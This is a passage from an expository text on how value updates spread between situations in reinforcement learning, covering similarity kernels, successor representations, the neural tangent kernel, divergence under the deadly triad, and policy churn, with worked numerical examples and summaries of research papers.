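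Some of the evidence comes from experiments, reviewed by Wu and colleagues, in which people choose repeatedly among many options to earn rewards. Options that are close together, share features or have strong links in a network give similar rewards. A Gaussian process model that adds a bonus for uncertain options best fits people's choices. Once fitted, the model also predicts their judgments about the rewards of options they never tried. This suggests that people carry value estimates from one option to another much as a kernel learner does, although a good fit doesn't establish that the brain runs the same calculation.

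A more basic weakness of distance as an explanation is that any two things are alike in countless ways, so "people generalise by similarity" predicts little until someone specifies which likenesses count. Those likenesses often aren't visible. In *Hippocampus mediates conceptual generalization of pain modulation* (2026), participants rated how similar new cues were to the ones they had learned about, and their ratings followed conceptual categories rather than appearance. How broadly people generalise also depends on how many examples they have seen. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Hendrickson and others in which people saw either 4 or 12 examples of a category. The extra examples made people generalise more narrowly when they were learning one category, and more broadly when they were learning two.

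### Shared futures

A reinforcement learner has to predict what will happen next, and places that are close together can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a maze has two parallel corridors separated by a thin wall that the agent can't cross. In the upper corridor, the agent walks through A, B and C and gets a reward of 10 when it steps out of C. In the lower one, it walks through D, E and F, which lie directly below A, B and C, and gets nothing. C and F are one square apart on the map, but their true values are 10 and 0.

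On its first trip through the upper corridor, the agent gets the reward, which produces an error of 10 at C. With the Gaussian kernel from earlier (σ = 2 squares) and α = 0.5, the estimate for C rises to 5, and the estimate for F rises to 4.41. At the entrance, the agent would now have some reason to try the lower corridor, although it has never found a reward there.

Peter Dayan proposed measuring similarity by where situations lead. The abstract of Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, states the principle: how far learning should carry over between two states depends on how similar their successors are. The successor representation describes each situation by the visits that follow it:

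M(s, x) = the average of (visit to x now) + γ(visit to x one step later) + γ²(visit to x two steps later) + …

where each visit counts as 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, and the agent starts at s and follows its policy. With γ = 0.9, the entries for A in the upper corridor are 1 for A itself, 0.9 for B, 0.81 for C and 0 for everything in the lower corridor. If T is the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one, then, as *Eigenvector successor representations* (2023) sets out, M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, where I counts the present visit.

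The value of a situation is its expected visits multiplied by the rewards:

V(s) = M(s, x₁)R(x₁) + M(s, x₂)R(x₂) + …

where R(x) is the average reward for the step out of x. For A this gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the true value from the first corridor example. The formula separates what the agent knows about getting around from what it knows about rewards. If someone moves the reward and the agent keeps the same policy, R changes but M doesn't.

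The agent can learn M with the same kind of update it uses for values. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain that a visit simply takes the place of the reward. After a move from s to s′, the learner changes every entry for s by

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α[1(s = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

where 1(s = x) is 1 if s and x are the same situation and 0 otherwise. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting one step later, which suits rewards that arrive on entering a situation.) No reward appears in this update, so an agent can learn M by wandering around.

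The learner measures similarity by using each situation's row of M as its list of features and comparing how much the lists overlap. The overlap is large when two situations lead to the same places. Here are the estimates after the single reward at C, assuming the agent has already learned M.

| | True value | Spread by distance | Spread by shared futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 3.03 | 4.05 |
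| B | 9 | 4.41 | 4.5 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 2.68 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 3.89 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 4.41 | 0 |

With shared futures, one reward brings all three upper squares exactly halfway to their true values and doesn't change the values in the lower corridor. The table learner needed three trips to bring A to just 1.01. The example is unusually clean because the corridors share no squares and the agent always walks the same way.

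The original wall example comes from Dayan's *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, in which an agent wanders around a grid with a wall in it. The squares (1,6) and (2,6) are neighbours on the grid but lie on opposite sides of the wall, so the agent rarely gets from one to the other quickly. Dayan added predictions of the agent's future visits to each square to its inputs, in some runs after it had explored for 6,000 steps without reward, and learning clearly improved.

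Sharing value across a wall does not always prevent fast learning. Dayan mentions that Chris Watkins had earlier trained an agent with overlapping tiles that shared information across a similar discontinuity, and it still learned quickly. An agent can often correct the false values by visiting the other side of the wall. The errors do more harm when the agent rarely goes there, or when it bootstraps. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* shows that temporal-difference learning amplifies such errors far more than Monte Carlo learning, because a false estimate for one square becomes part of the target for the squares before it.

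Shared futures are also an imperfect measure of similarity, because they depend on what the agent currently does. After 2,000 rewarded iterations, Dayan's agent took nearly the best route to the goal, but its predictions no longer reflected most of the grid's layout. The entries for squares on its usual route were substantial, while those for squares off it were approaching zero. Two neighbouring squares with no wall between them may then have little in common if the agent's fixed routes from them diverge. Such predictions are adequate for evaluating the current routes but a poor basis for learning new ones.

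Counting visits square by square also misses similarities between different places. If a second building has an identical corridor with an identical coin at the end, the two corridors still share no squares. Successor features, which Carvalho and colleagues describe, predict future features, such as coins and doors, instead of future squares. The two corridors then look alike to the learner, but it again needs a good set of features.

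### The gradients of a neural network

A neural network has similarity weights even if nobody has chosen any. Write f(x) for its output at situation x, for example a value estimate, and θ for its parameters. The gradient ∇f(x) is a list with one entry per parameter, showing how fast the output at x would change if that parameter increased. After an error δ at situation s, the learner changes the parameters by

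Δθ = αδ∇f(s)

If the change is small, its effect on the output at any other situation x is approximately the gradient at x multiplied entry by entry with the change, and added up:

change in f(x) ≈ ∇f(x)·Δθ = αδ ∇f(x)·∇f(s)

This is the formula for feature overlap, with gradients in place of features. For a weighted sum of features, the gradient at x is φ(x), so the formula is exact. For a neural network, the product ∇f(x)·∇f(s) is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is large when changing the same parameters in the same direction raises the output at both x and s. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, "empirical" means that the kernel is specific to a particular network and its current parameters.

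A network with three parameters is enough to show how the kernel can change. Let x₁ be 1 if a room has a carpet and x₂ be 1 if it has a window, with 0 otherwise. The network first computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and then multiplies the result by u. Its kernel is

K(x, y) = u²(x·y) + (w·x)(w·y)

At the start, u is 1 and both w₁ and w₂ are 0. A room with both a carpet and a window then has a weight of 1 with a carpet-only room and with a window-only room. The agent visits the carpet-only room and gets a reward of 10, which ends the episode. With α = 0.1, w₁ rises to 1, and u and w₂ don't change. The room with both features now has a weight of 2 with the carpet-only room, but still 1 with the window-only room. After this one reward, sharing a carpet counts more toward similarity than sharing a window.

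The formula is accurate only for small updates, as a second visit to the carpet-only room shows. The room's estimate is now 1, so the error is 9, and its weight with itself is 2. The formula predicts a rise of 0.1 × 9 × 2 = 1.8, to 2.8, but the estimate rises to 3.61 because u and w₁ both increase and the network multiplies them. With a step size of 0.01 for the second visit, the formula would predict 1.18 and the estimate would rise to 1.188.

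The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, also matters. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that many popular optimisers change parameters in ways that differ considerably from the plain gradient step. Some use momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into each step, so an estimate can move because of an earlier update at a third situation. Others give each parameter its own step size, which changes how much each entry of the two gradients contributes to their product. Lyle and colleagues therefore measured the actual changes in a network's outputs instead of relying on gradient products.

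#### When the kernel stays fixed

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel of a fully connected network approaches a fixed limit as its layers become infinitely wide. In a finite network, the kernel depends on the random starting parameters and changes during training, but both effects disappear in the limit. Each hidden unit then changes by a vanishing amount, but there are so many that together they can still change the output. Training such a network amounts to kernel learning with a kernel that the designer could have computed beforehand from the depth, activation function and scale of the starting parameters.

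The rule of thumb that wide networks have fixed kernels is too simple, because it depends on how the designer scales the parameters. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) points out that under the scaling people typically use, the initial kernel grows without limit as the network gets wider.

The fixed kernel also brings back the problem with the wall. In Jacot and colleagues' formula, the weight between two inputs depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. If two game screens differ by a few pixels, the weight between them is almost as high as the weight between each screen and itself, even if those pixels show whether the exit is open or locked. An infinitely wide network of this kind can learn to give the two screens different values, but it will always treat them as similar.

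#### When training changes it

In a network of ordinary size, the kernel usually changes during training. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the standard distinction between a linear regime, where the kernel stays relatively static, and a feature-learning regime, where it changes. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied the direction of this change. Their measure, kernel-target alignment, is high when the kernel gives large positive weights to pairs of examples with the same label and low or negative weights to pairs with different labels. Suppose two examples have opposite labels, +1 and −1, and the kernel gives each a weight of 1 with itself. The alignment is 0.11 if the weight between the two examples is 0.8, 0.71 if it is 0, and 1 if it is −1.

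Jiang and colleagues trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 photographs to tell two classes apart. Alignment rose unevenly during training, with jumps and occasional reversals. It ended higher with larger learning rates, even though the researchers stopped every run at roughly the same training error. A small vision transformer, which processes images using attention, showed the same pattern. In these networks, training moved the kernel towards assigning high similarity to examples with the same answer, whatever they looked like.

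The kernel also changes during value learning, but it's less clear that it comes to match the correct answers, because only the photograph experiments give direct evidence of this. The photographs had fixed labels, whereas a bootstrapping agent's targets shift as its estimates change. Lyle and colleagues found that after temporal-difference training in games with frequent rewards, networks spread value less between situations than they had before training.

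### Learned task structure

In an early simulation, Shepard and Kannappan showed how past tasks can reshape similarity. Their network responded to 20 stimuli arranged in a row, such as tones of rising pitch. Its hidden units covered overlapping stretches of the row, some narrow and some wide, and a response spread from one stimulus to another through the units they shared. After training on one stimulus, the response fell off exponentially with distance from it. They then trained ten responses in turn, rewarding each only for stimuli 10 to 14, and let the connections to the hidden units change too. When they next trained a new response on stimulus 10 alone, it spread less across the boundaries of that range. The network had learned where along the row differences mattered, although this took much longer than learning the responses.

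Grossman, Hedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics and Structure of Generalization During Reinforcement Learning*, used the same task to look for learned structure in people and in networks. The 62 participants played the role of estate agents. On each trial they saw a client and then two houses, chose the house they thought the client would prefer, and received a satisfaction score from 0 to 100. A feature of the client, such as wearing glasses, determined which of two types the client belonged to, and each type had its own taste in houses. Other features of clients and houses made no difference. To score well, participants had to learn which features to ignore and when a client's type changed the value of a house.

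The researchers compared two models of the participants' choices. One treated each of the 32 client-house pairs separately, so feedback on one pair did not affect the others. The other grouped the pairs into the 8 states that mattered for the task, so feedback on one pair applied to every pair in the same state. The 8-state model described the choices of the 45 successful learners significantly better. Brain scans also supported this model. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, activity patterns on trials from the same state were more alike after learning than before.

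This is good evidence that successful learners shared what they learned across pairs, but weaker evidence for exactly those eight states, because the only alternative tested was a model with no sharing. A model that spread feedback according to the number of features two pairs had in common might also have fit better than the no-sharing model. The comparison also excludes the 17 people who didn't learn the task successfully, so it can't show how often people find the structure.

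The network experiment gives a closer view of individual updates. Grossman and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on the same trial sequences that the participants had seen. Each network received the client as input first, then the houses. After each choice, it received feedback on the chosen house and updated its weights once. The researchers recorded the hidden activity for every possible item immediately before and after that update.

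One piece of feedback shifted the hidden activity for all items with the same client type in a coordinated way, and performance improved more for items in that context than for items in the other. A control analysis ruled out the simplest explanation, that some hidden units just respond to one client type. The similarity that guided each update therefore came from the task and developed as the network learned to separate the two contexts.

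The study was designed to look for the same shift in people. Participants also judged client-house pairs without feedback, before and after blocks of learning trials, so the researchers can check whether feedback on one pair shifts brain activity for others. That analysis was still under way when they published. Both the people and the networks learned an abstract version of the task, but so far only the networks have shown the coordinated shift after a single piece of feedback.

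Learned structure can mislead a learner when the task changes. Suppose a learner predicts which houses clients will like, and hats have never affected their preferences. It may treat all clients with glasses as the same. If hats then start to matter, and a client with glasses and a hat hates a house with a garden, the learner will lower its estimate of gardens for every client with glasses. It may take many more unexpected outcomes before it starts to separate clients by their hats.

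### High similarity does not mean equal value

A similarity weight, whatever its source, describes how much an update at one situation changes the estimate at another. It doesn't measure whether the two deserve the same value. For example, C and F have a Gaussian weight of 0.88 but true values of 10 and 0, and two identical prizes in unrelated games may deserve the same value and still have a weight of 0. Lyle and colleagues likewise note that the kernel shows how an update at one state affects the estimate at another, but not how close their initial values are.

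A high weight also makes two estimates slow to separate. Suppose a learner gets repeated feedback on C and F, corrects both at once, and ignores the other squares. With α = 0.5, the first round takes C to 5 and F to 4.41. Their average is already 4.7, close to the correct 5, but the gap between them is only 0.59 when it should be 10. The gap takes 12 rounds to reach half its correct size, with the estimates then at about 7.6 and 2.4.

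Jacot and colleagues describe how learning speed varies when the kernel and the targets are fixed. Learning is fastest for the patterns of values that the kernel supports most strongly, such as "both squares are fairly good", and slowest for those it barely supports, such as "C is good and F is bad".

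## When spread updates disturb their own targets

In the last example, the false estimate for F faded because the learner kept getting the same feedback about it. A bootstrapping agent, however, computes part of its feedback from its own estimates. Its target for situation s is r + γV(s′), so an update at s can change the target by spreading to s′. If the target moves less than the estimate does, the agent only needs more updates to reach it. If the target moves further, the agent never reaches it, and its estimates grow without limit.

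### A target that runs away

An example with two situations, s and s′, and one parameter, w, shows how a spread update can disturb its own target. The estimate for s is w, and the estimate for s′ is 2w. Every step from s leads to s′, and there is no reward anywhere, so both true values are 0, and setting w to 0 would make both estimates exact. Suppose w starts at 1 and the agent updates only at s, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1.

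The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate is 1, so the error is 0.8. The update raises w by 0.08, to 1.08. That also raises the estimate for s′ to 2.16 and the target to 1.944. The target has risen more than the estimate, so the error grows to 0.864. Every update makes w 8% larger, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200. A smaller step size only slows this growth, and with α = 0.01, w still grows by 0.8% per update.

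In kernel terms, an error δ at s changes the estimate for s by αδK(s,s) and its target by γαδK(s′,s). The next error at s is therefore

δ × (1 + α[γK(s′,s) − K(s,s)])

so errors grow whenever γK(s′,s) > K(s,s). In the example, K(s,s) is 1 × 1 = 1 and K(s′,s) is 2 × 1 = 2, so the comparison is 1.8 against 1. The reward doesn't appear in this condition, so any nonzero error will grow, whatever the rewards are.

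A Gaussian kernel can't meet the condition with a single pair, because no situation has a higher weight with another situation than with itself, but several updates together can meet it. In an earlier example, P and Q had a weight of 0 with each other and 0.7 with X, so estimates of 10 at P and Q produced an estimate of 14 at X. Suppose P and Q both lead to X without reward, and the agent updates at P and Q but never at X. The target for P and Q is then 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, above their estimates of 10. With α = 0.1, all three estimates grow by 2.6% per round. A learner that averages stored outcomes would put X at 10 and the target at 9, and its estimates would shrink towards the true value of 0.

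### The deadly triad

A runaway like this requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from experience gathered with another. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad". Leemon Baird published a well-known example in 1995, and John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published another in 1997.

Removing any one ingredient stops the growth in the two-situation example. With a table instead of a shared parameter, the estimate for s′ stays at 2 and the estimate for s settles at 1.8, which is wrong but stable. With full returns instead of bootstrapping, the target is always 0 and w shrinks by 10% per update.

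The example is off-policy because an agent that walked from s to s′ would update at both. Suppose the episode ends at s′ with no reward. The error there is −2w, and the update changes w by 0.1 × 2 × (−2w) = −0.4w. One trip through both situations then multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.65, so the estimates quickly approach 0. They grow again only if the agent updates at s at least seven times for every update at s′. Whether the estimates grow therefore depends on how often the agent corrects the situations used in its targets, compared with how often it uses them.

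### Deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, and its target uses the highest estimated value in the next situation. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of it. Much of that experience comes from older versions of the policy, so deep Q-learning has all three ingredients.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, wrote the average effect of one update on all the estimates in a single line:

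Q ← Q + αKD(T*Q − Q)

Q is the list of estimates, with one entry for each action in each situation. T*Q is the list of targets, so T*Q − Q is the list of errors. D holds each entry's share of the buffer, and K holds the similarity weights, which for a neural network come from the empirical neural tangent kernel. The formula leaves out a remainder that is small when the step is small. Bootstrapping supplies the targets, off-policy data determines D, and function approximation determines K. The formula multiplies K, D and the errors together, so the effect of each depends on the other two.

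Achiam and colleagues then looked for conditions under which every update shrinks the largest gap between an estimate and the value under the best policy. For a fixed kernel, they proved that this happens if the step size is small enough and, for every entry,

(1 + γ) × (spread from all other entries) ≤ (1 − γ) × (the entry's effect on itself)

where both sides take account of how often each entry appears in the buffer. With γ = 0.9, the spread from all other entries together can be at most about 5% of the entry's effect on itself. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the limit is about 0.5%. Achiam and colleagues call this condition extremely restrictive and point out that it may not explain why such methods so often work. Learning can be stable without meeting it, so the proof supports a tendency (more spread, less stability) and doesn't give a usable threshold.

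Missing data could also start runaway growth in the value estimates. If the buffer contains few examples of an action, the estimates for that action change mostly through spread from updates to other actions. If that spread pushes them slightly too high, the targets for earlier situations rise too. The agent then raises its estimates for those situations, and these updates spread back to the rare action. A network with little spread would leave the rare action's estimates near their initial values, which would make other estimates inaccurate but wouldn't necessarily make them grow.

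The amount of spread depends on the network's design. Achiam and colleagues computed the kernels of untrained networks on 1,000 situation-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. Deeper networks had more spread relative to each pair's effect on itself, while width made no clear difference. Networks with ReLU units, a very common type, tended to have the most.

### Cancelling spread within a batch

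Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, Preconditioned Q-Networks (PreQN), is designed to make each update behave like an update to a table. For each batch, the learner computes the similarity weights between all entries. It then solves a set of equations for adjusted errors that would move every estimate in the batch by the same fraction of its original error. Finally, it shrinks the step until the actual changes line up closely with the intended ones.

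The situations A, B and C from earlier have weights K(A,B) = 0.6, K(A,C) = 0.1 and K(B,C) = 0.3. Suppose α is 0.5 and the batch contains A, with an error of 1, and B, with an error of 0.

| Change in estimate | A | B | C (not in the batch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel update | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| With adjusted errors | 0.5 | 0 | −0.06 |

The adjusted errors are 1.56 at A and −0.94 at B. The negative error at B cancels the spread from A to B, but it also spreads to C. The method controls only what happens inside the batch, and C is outside it, so C's estimate now falls instead of rising.

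Achiam and colleagues tested PreQN on five simulated robots against two standard methods, TD3 and SAC. It did better on some, such as Ant and Swimmer, and worse on others, such as Hopper. Removing the spread within each batch let PreQN work without several of the usual safeguards, including a target network, which is a delayed copy of the value network that supplies the targets. However, their PreQN implementation was more than 50% slower than their SAC implementation. PreQN also still diverged occasionally with ReLU units, and taking smaller steps fixed that but noticeably reduced performance.

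### Holding the target still

A target network addresses the same problem by making the targets change more slowly. In one common version, the agent computes its targets from a frozen copy of the network and replaces the copy only occasionally. This gives the estimates time to settle before the targets change again.

Freezing the target doesn't stop w from growing in the two-situation example. While the frozen copy has w = 1, the target stays at 1.8 and the estimate settles there. The next copy has w = 1.8 and a target of 3.24, so w grows by 80% with each copy. But frozen targets can work in other cases. Che and colleagues proved in 2024 that learning from a fixed dataset with periodic target updates converges, under mild assumptions, for linear networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data.

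St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, extended the analysis to deep networks in the limit of infinite width. They freeze the targets for a stretch of training and let the batches change from one stretch to the next. Within each stretch, the learner has a fixed kernel and fixed targets, so its estimates follow an exact formula. If X is the batch and t is the training time spent on it, the estimate for any situation x changes by

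K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−tK(X,X))) × (errors on the batch)

where K(X,X) is the table of weights within the batch and I is the identity matrix. When t is small, this is close to the ordinary kernel update. When t is very large, the network fits the whole batch exactly, and the change equals that of a full PreQN step. With the weights for A, B and C, the estimate for C would first rise and then end up 0.125 below where it started. So the direction of the spread can depend on how long the network trains on a batch, even when its kernel never changes.

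St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the formula as a learner in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. They also used the formula to search for promising actions to try. This raised the average score after 1,000 learning steps from 0.74 to 1.02 with the better of two deep Q-learning methods.

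This stable learning occurred in one small world, and the researchers aided it by periodically pausing data collection and reducing the step size within each round of training. The formula also treats the targets as fixed within each stretch, so it doesn't determine when repeatedly replacing the targets makes the estimates grow without limit, as it does in the two-situation example.

### Too little spread

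In practice, deep value networks often have the opposite problem. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured interference as the product of the gradients at two situations and compared value learning with supervised learning. To make the comparison fair, they turned image classification into a game. The agent first sees only an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of a picture. It can move the window in four directions to reveal more, or guess one of ten classes. The game ends when the agent guesses correctly or after 20 steps.

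Bengio and colleagues trained value-learning agents on this game and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures, using the same network designs. They then measured the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new pictures than on its training pictures. Classifiers with less interference had smaller gaps, with a correlation above 0.9. Among value learners with enough training data, networks with less interference had larger gaps and seemed to have memorised their training situations. The result for value learners is less solid, because no clear trend remained when the researchers pooled the results across all amounts of training data.

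An experiment on three Atari games measured spread more directly, by checking how much one learning update at a situation changed the loss (the squared prediction error) in situations up to 30 time steps before or after it. When networks learned fixed targets from a trained agent, an update usually reduced the loss in neighbouring situations too, especially within about 10 time steps. With Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and shrank faster with distance in time.

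One reason may be that bootstrapped errors often have opposite signs at neighbouring situations. Suppose there are no rewards, γ is 1 and an agent passes through a row of situations. If its estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each step produces an error of +1, so an update at one situation also helps at the others. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1, and an update that raises all the estimates worsens those with an error of −1. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, agents did much worse when their networks combined high interference with errors whose signs often flipped.

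Bengio and colleagues also varied how much the targets relied on bootstrapping. The more the targets depended on rewards the agent had actually received, the more similar the gradients were at neighbouring situations. This supports their hypothesis that bootstrapping reduces spread, although they say they can't yet fully explain the mechanism.

### Why bootstrapping teaches a network to separate situations

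Lyle and colleagues offered an explanation in 2022. Suppose two situations always lead to each other, and γ is 0.9. If both estimates are too high by 1, both targets are too high by 0.9, so each error (the target minus the estimate) is −0.1. If the first estimate is too high by 1 and the second is too low by 1, the first situation's target is too low by 0.9 and its error is −1.9. Bootstrapping therefore corrects the difference between the two estimates 19 times as fast as it corrects their average, whereas learning from full returns corrects both at the same speed.

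The same holds for longer chains. Temporal-difference learning quickly learns patterns that change abruptly from one step to the next, and slowly learns patterns that are smooth over time. A kernel learner with fixed targets usually learns the smooth patterns first. Lyle and colleagues argue that a bootstrapping network has to fit jagged targets early in training, and does so by learning to treat successive situations separately.

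To test this, Lyle and colleagues took a set of transitions, made one learning step on the first, and recorded how much the network's estimate changed at every situation in the set. They repeated this from the same starting network for each of the other transitions. The results form an update matrix, with one row per learning step and one column per situation. For a table, only the diagonal is nonzero, so the rank of the matrix (the number of independent rows) equals the number of situations. For a learner with a single parameter, such as w above, every row is a multiple of the same pattern, so the rank is 1. Lyle and colleagues ignored negligible components when they calculated the rank. A high update rank means the network updates situations nearly independently, and a low one means its updates share a few broad patterns.

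In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank rose during training to well above that of an untrained network, and the update matrices came to resemble those of a tabular learner. In games where the agent received no reward, the rank stayed low. This fits the explanation, because without rewards there are no abrupt changes in value to learn.

Policy gradients don't train the actor to match bootstrapped values, so Lyle and colleagues expected actors' updates to keep spreading across situations more than critics' updates. They compared PPO, which used one network for both actor and critic, with DAAC, which used separate networks. They trained both on 10 levels per game in ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank early in training in every game, while the actors started with the lowest. Some actors overtook the critic later,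 so the contrast applies mainly to early training, when a reward probably changes the agent's actions across situations in a more coordinated way than it changes the critic's estimates.

Lyle and colleagues addressed this problem with distillation, training a fresh network to imitate the finished one. The new network gets fixed targets from the start, so it doesn't have to fit the jagged early ones. On four Atari games, distilled networks chose more consistent actions when the researchers added noise to the screen. Networks that copied only the original's actions matched or nearly matched its score in three of the games. On ProcGen, copies of PPO actors had generalisation gaps no larger than the originals' and did significantly better on new levels in five games.

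Distillation clearly works, but these results don't show that it works by restoring spread. A distilled network has new starting parameters, fixed targets and no temporal-difference updates, and any of these could explain some of the improvement. Restoring spread while the agent is still bootstrapping could also make value learning less stable. Lyle and colleagues note that weak spread probably helps keep it stable, which fits Achiam and colleagues' analysis. Distilling after training avoids this risk because the agent no longer needs to bootstrap.

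### Policy churn

Even when updates spread little value, they can change an agent's choices in many situations. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often one update changed the action with the highest estimated value, using situations from the replay buffer in 15 Atari games. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations for the DoubleDQN agent and about 6% for the R2D2 agent. DoubleDQN's batches contained only 32 transitions, so nearly all of the changes must have been in situations outside the batch.

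In an informal survey of more than 50 people who work with such agents, including three of the inventors of deep Q-networks, the median guess was that it would take 1,000 updates for 10% of preferred actions to change, but it took only about one. Over the 10 million updates of a typical training run, the preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times. On Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed with each update after the agent's score had stopped improving.

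These results can be consistent with the findings of weak interference because the studies measured different things. Bengio and colleagues measured changes in the loss, and Lyle and colleagues measured how independent the updates were. Even a very small change in value can change which action the agent prefers. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10 now, and another leads to the same reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, their values are 10 and 9.9, so the preferred action changes if an update lowers the first estimate by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06. Schaul and colleagues found that an algorithm that widens the gaps between action values substantially reduced churn, which supports this explanation. An agent can still play well while its preferred action constantly changes, because many of the changes are between actions of nearly equal value.

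Unlike a runaway estimate, churn doesn't require bootstrapping. It stayed high when Schaul and colleagues continued training a partly trained agent on a fixed distribution of data, and also when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with full returns. It fell sharply only when they froze most of the network, so that the agent learned a weighted sum of fixed features. Their best explanation is that churn comes from noisy updates to a deep network in which any update can affect every situation and action.

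Some churn is useful because it makes the agent try different actions. Agents like DoubleDQN usually take a random action now and then to explore. In many games, Schaul and colleagues could turn this off after the first 2% of training without hurting performance. When they also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour, by letting an older copy of the network choose the actions, performance often collapsed. However, the agent needs much less churn than it produces. Copying the network about once every 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit.

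### Reducing churn

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) studies how churn in values and churn in actions might reinforce each other. An update to the critic changes its estimates outside the batch, and those estimates guide the next update to the actor. That update changes the actor's choices outside the batch too, and those choices determine which estimates the critic uses in its next targets. PPO limits how far action probabilities can move, but it enforces the limit only for situations in the batch, so it doesn't prevent this.

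The CHAIN method draws a second random batch at each step and adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on it. CHAIN calculates the penalty by comparing the current network with the one from the previous step, because the changes it would ideally penalize, those from the coming update, aren't available yet.

CHAIN reduced churn and improved DoubleDQN's scores on a set of small Atari-like games. It also improved PPO on most of the simulated robots Tang and Berseth tried, with large gains for bigger networks. When networks were four times the usual width, it raised PPO's average score from 3,014 to 4,917 on Ant and from 2,998 to 4,831 on Humanoid. The results were weaker elsewhere. For TD3 and SAC, reducing churn in the actor often helped, but reducing it in the critic made only a slight difference. In six maze tasks where the agent learned from a fixed dataset, each of the penalty's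 two versions lowered the average score on one task, although neither drop was clearly larger than the noise.

There is good evidence that limiting churn can help, but less evidence for the full cycle that Tang and Berseth describe. A penalty on changing outputs slows learning in general, which could stabilise training even if value churn and action churn didn't amplify each other. These results are consistent with the finding that churn helps exploration, because CHAIN only reduces churn and agents seem to need only a fraction of it.

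Churn may decline as training progresses. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses a related measure, the difference between successive policies, and describes policies as becoming more stable over training. Schaul and colleagues' older measurements only partly support this, since churn fell late in training for R2D2 but not for DoubleDQN.

### Churn and the loss of plasticity

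Spread may also affect whether a network can keep learning. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that two standard value-learning agents gradually lost the ability to learn when their environment kept changing. By the end, only a tiny fraction of the units in their networks produced any output. Using a different type of unit reduced the problem, but new learning still disrupted what the agents had already learned.

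Tang and Berseth suggested that churn contributes to this loss. If every situation has a high similarity weight with every other, the kernel matrix has a low rank, so the network can change its estimates in only a few independent ways. Other researchers had already linked a low rank to lost plasticity. CHAIN pushes the weights between different situations towards zero, so it should help keep the rank high.

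Later papers support parts of this account but make churn look like one cause among several. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) also describes churn reduction as a way of suppressing the weights between situations, but it attributes lost plasticity mainly to the replay buffer's contents shifting over time, which makes the gradients smaller. Its method changes how the agent samples old experience, which it presents as a complement to controlling the kernel. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) poses a more serious problem for the churn account. It reports that once a network has lost the directions in which its parameters learn quickly, learning fails even if its outputs are stable, so an agent could have little churn and still be unable to learn.

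### Different runs, different choices

Small differences in estimated value also help explain why agents trained on the same rewards can learn different preferences. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that separate runs of one algorithm can earn similar returns and still behave differently. Their solution makes choices less sensitive to small differences in the estimates.

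Hussing and colleagues use agents that choose actions at random, favoring those with higher estimated values. A setting called the temperature determines how strongly the estimates affect the probabilities. With estimates of 10 and 9.9 and a temperature of 1, the agent picks the first action about 52% of the time. If the estimates are swapped in another run, it picks that action about 48% of the time, whereas an agent that always picked the highest estimate would switch completely. Hussing and colleagues proved that if the temperature rises in proportion to the largest disagreement between two sets of estimates, the difference between the resulting policies stays below a fixed limit. They studied differences between runs, but the proof holds for any two sets of estimates, so the limit should also apply to the churn from a single update.

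An agent has no access to the estimates from another run, so one method trains two critics and uses the disagreement between them instead. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the differences between the policies from separate runs by up to a factor of 100. Performance stayed competitive, but the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn.

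## Which preferences a history of rewards leaves behind

Separate training runs can produce different preferences by chance, but the order of an agent's rewards can also change its preferences, even when nothing is random. Each new reward changes estimates that earlier rewards have already shaped, so even a learner with a fixed kernel can reach different estimates if it learns the same two facts in a different order.

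### The same rewards in a different order

Situations A, B and C have the same similarity weights as before: K(A,B) = 0.6, K(A,C) = 0.1 and K(B,C) = 0.3. This time the agent always gets a reward of 1 at A and 0 at B. Each episode ends after A or B, so there is no bootstrapping. All estimates start at 0, and the agent never visits C.

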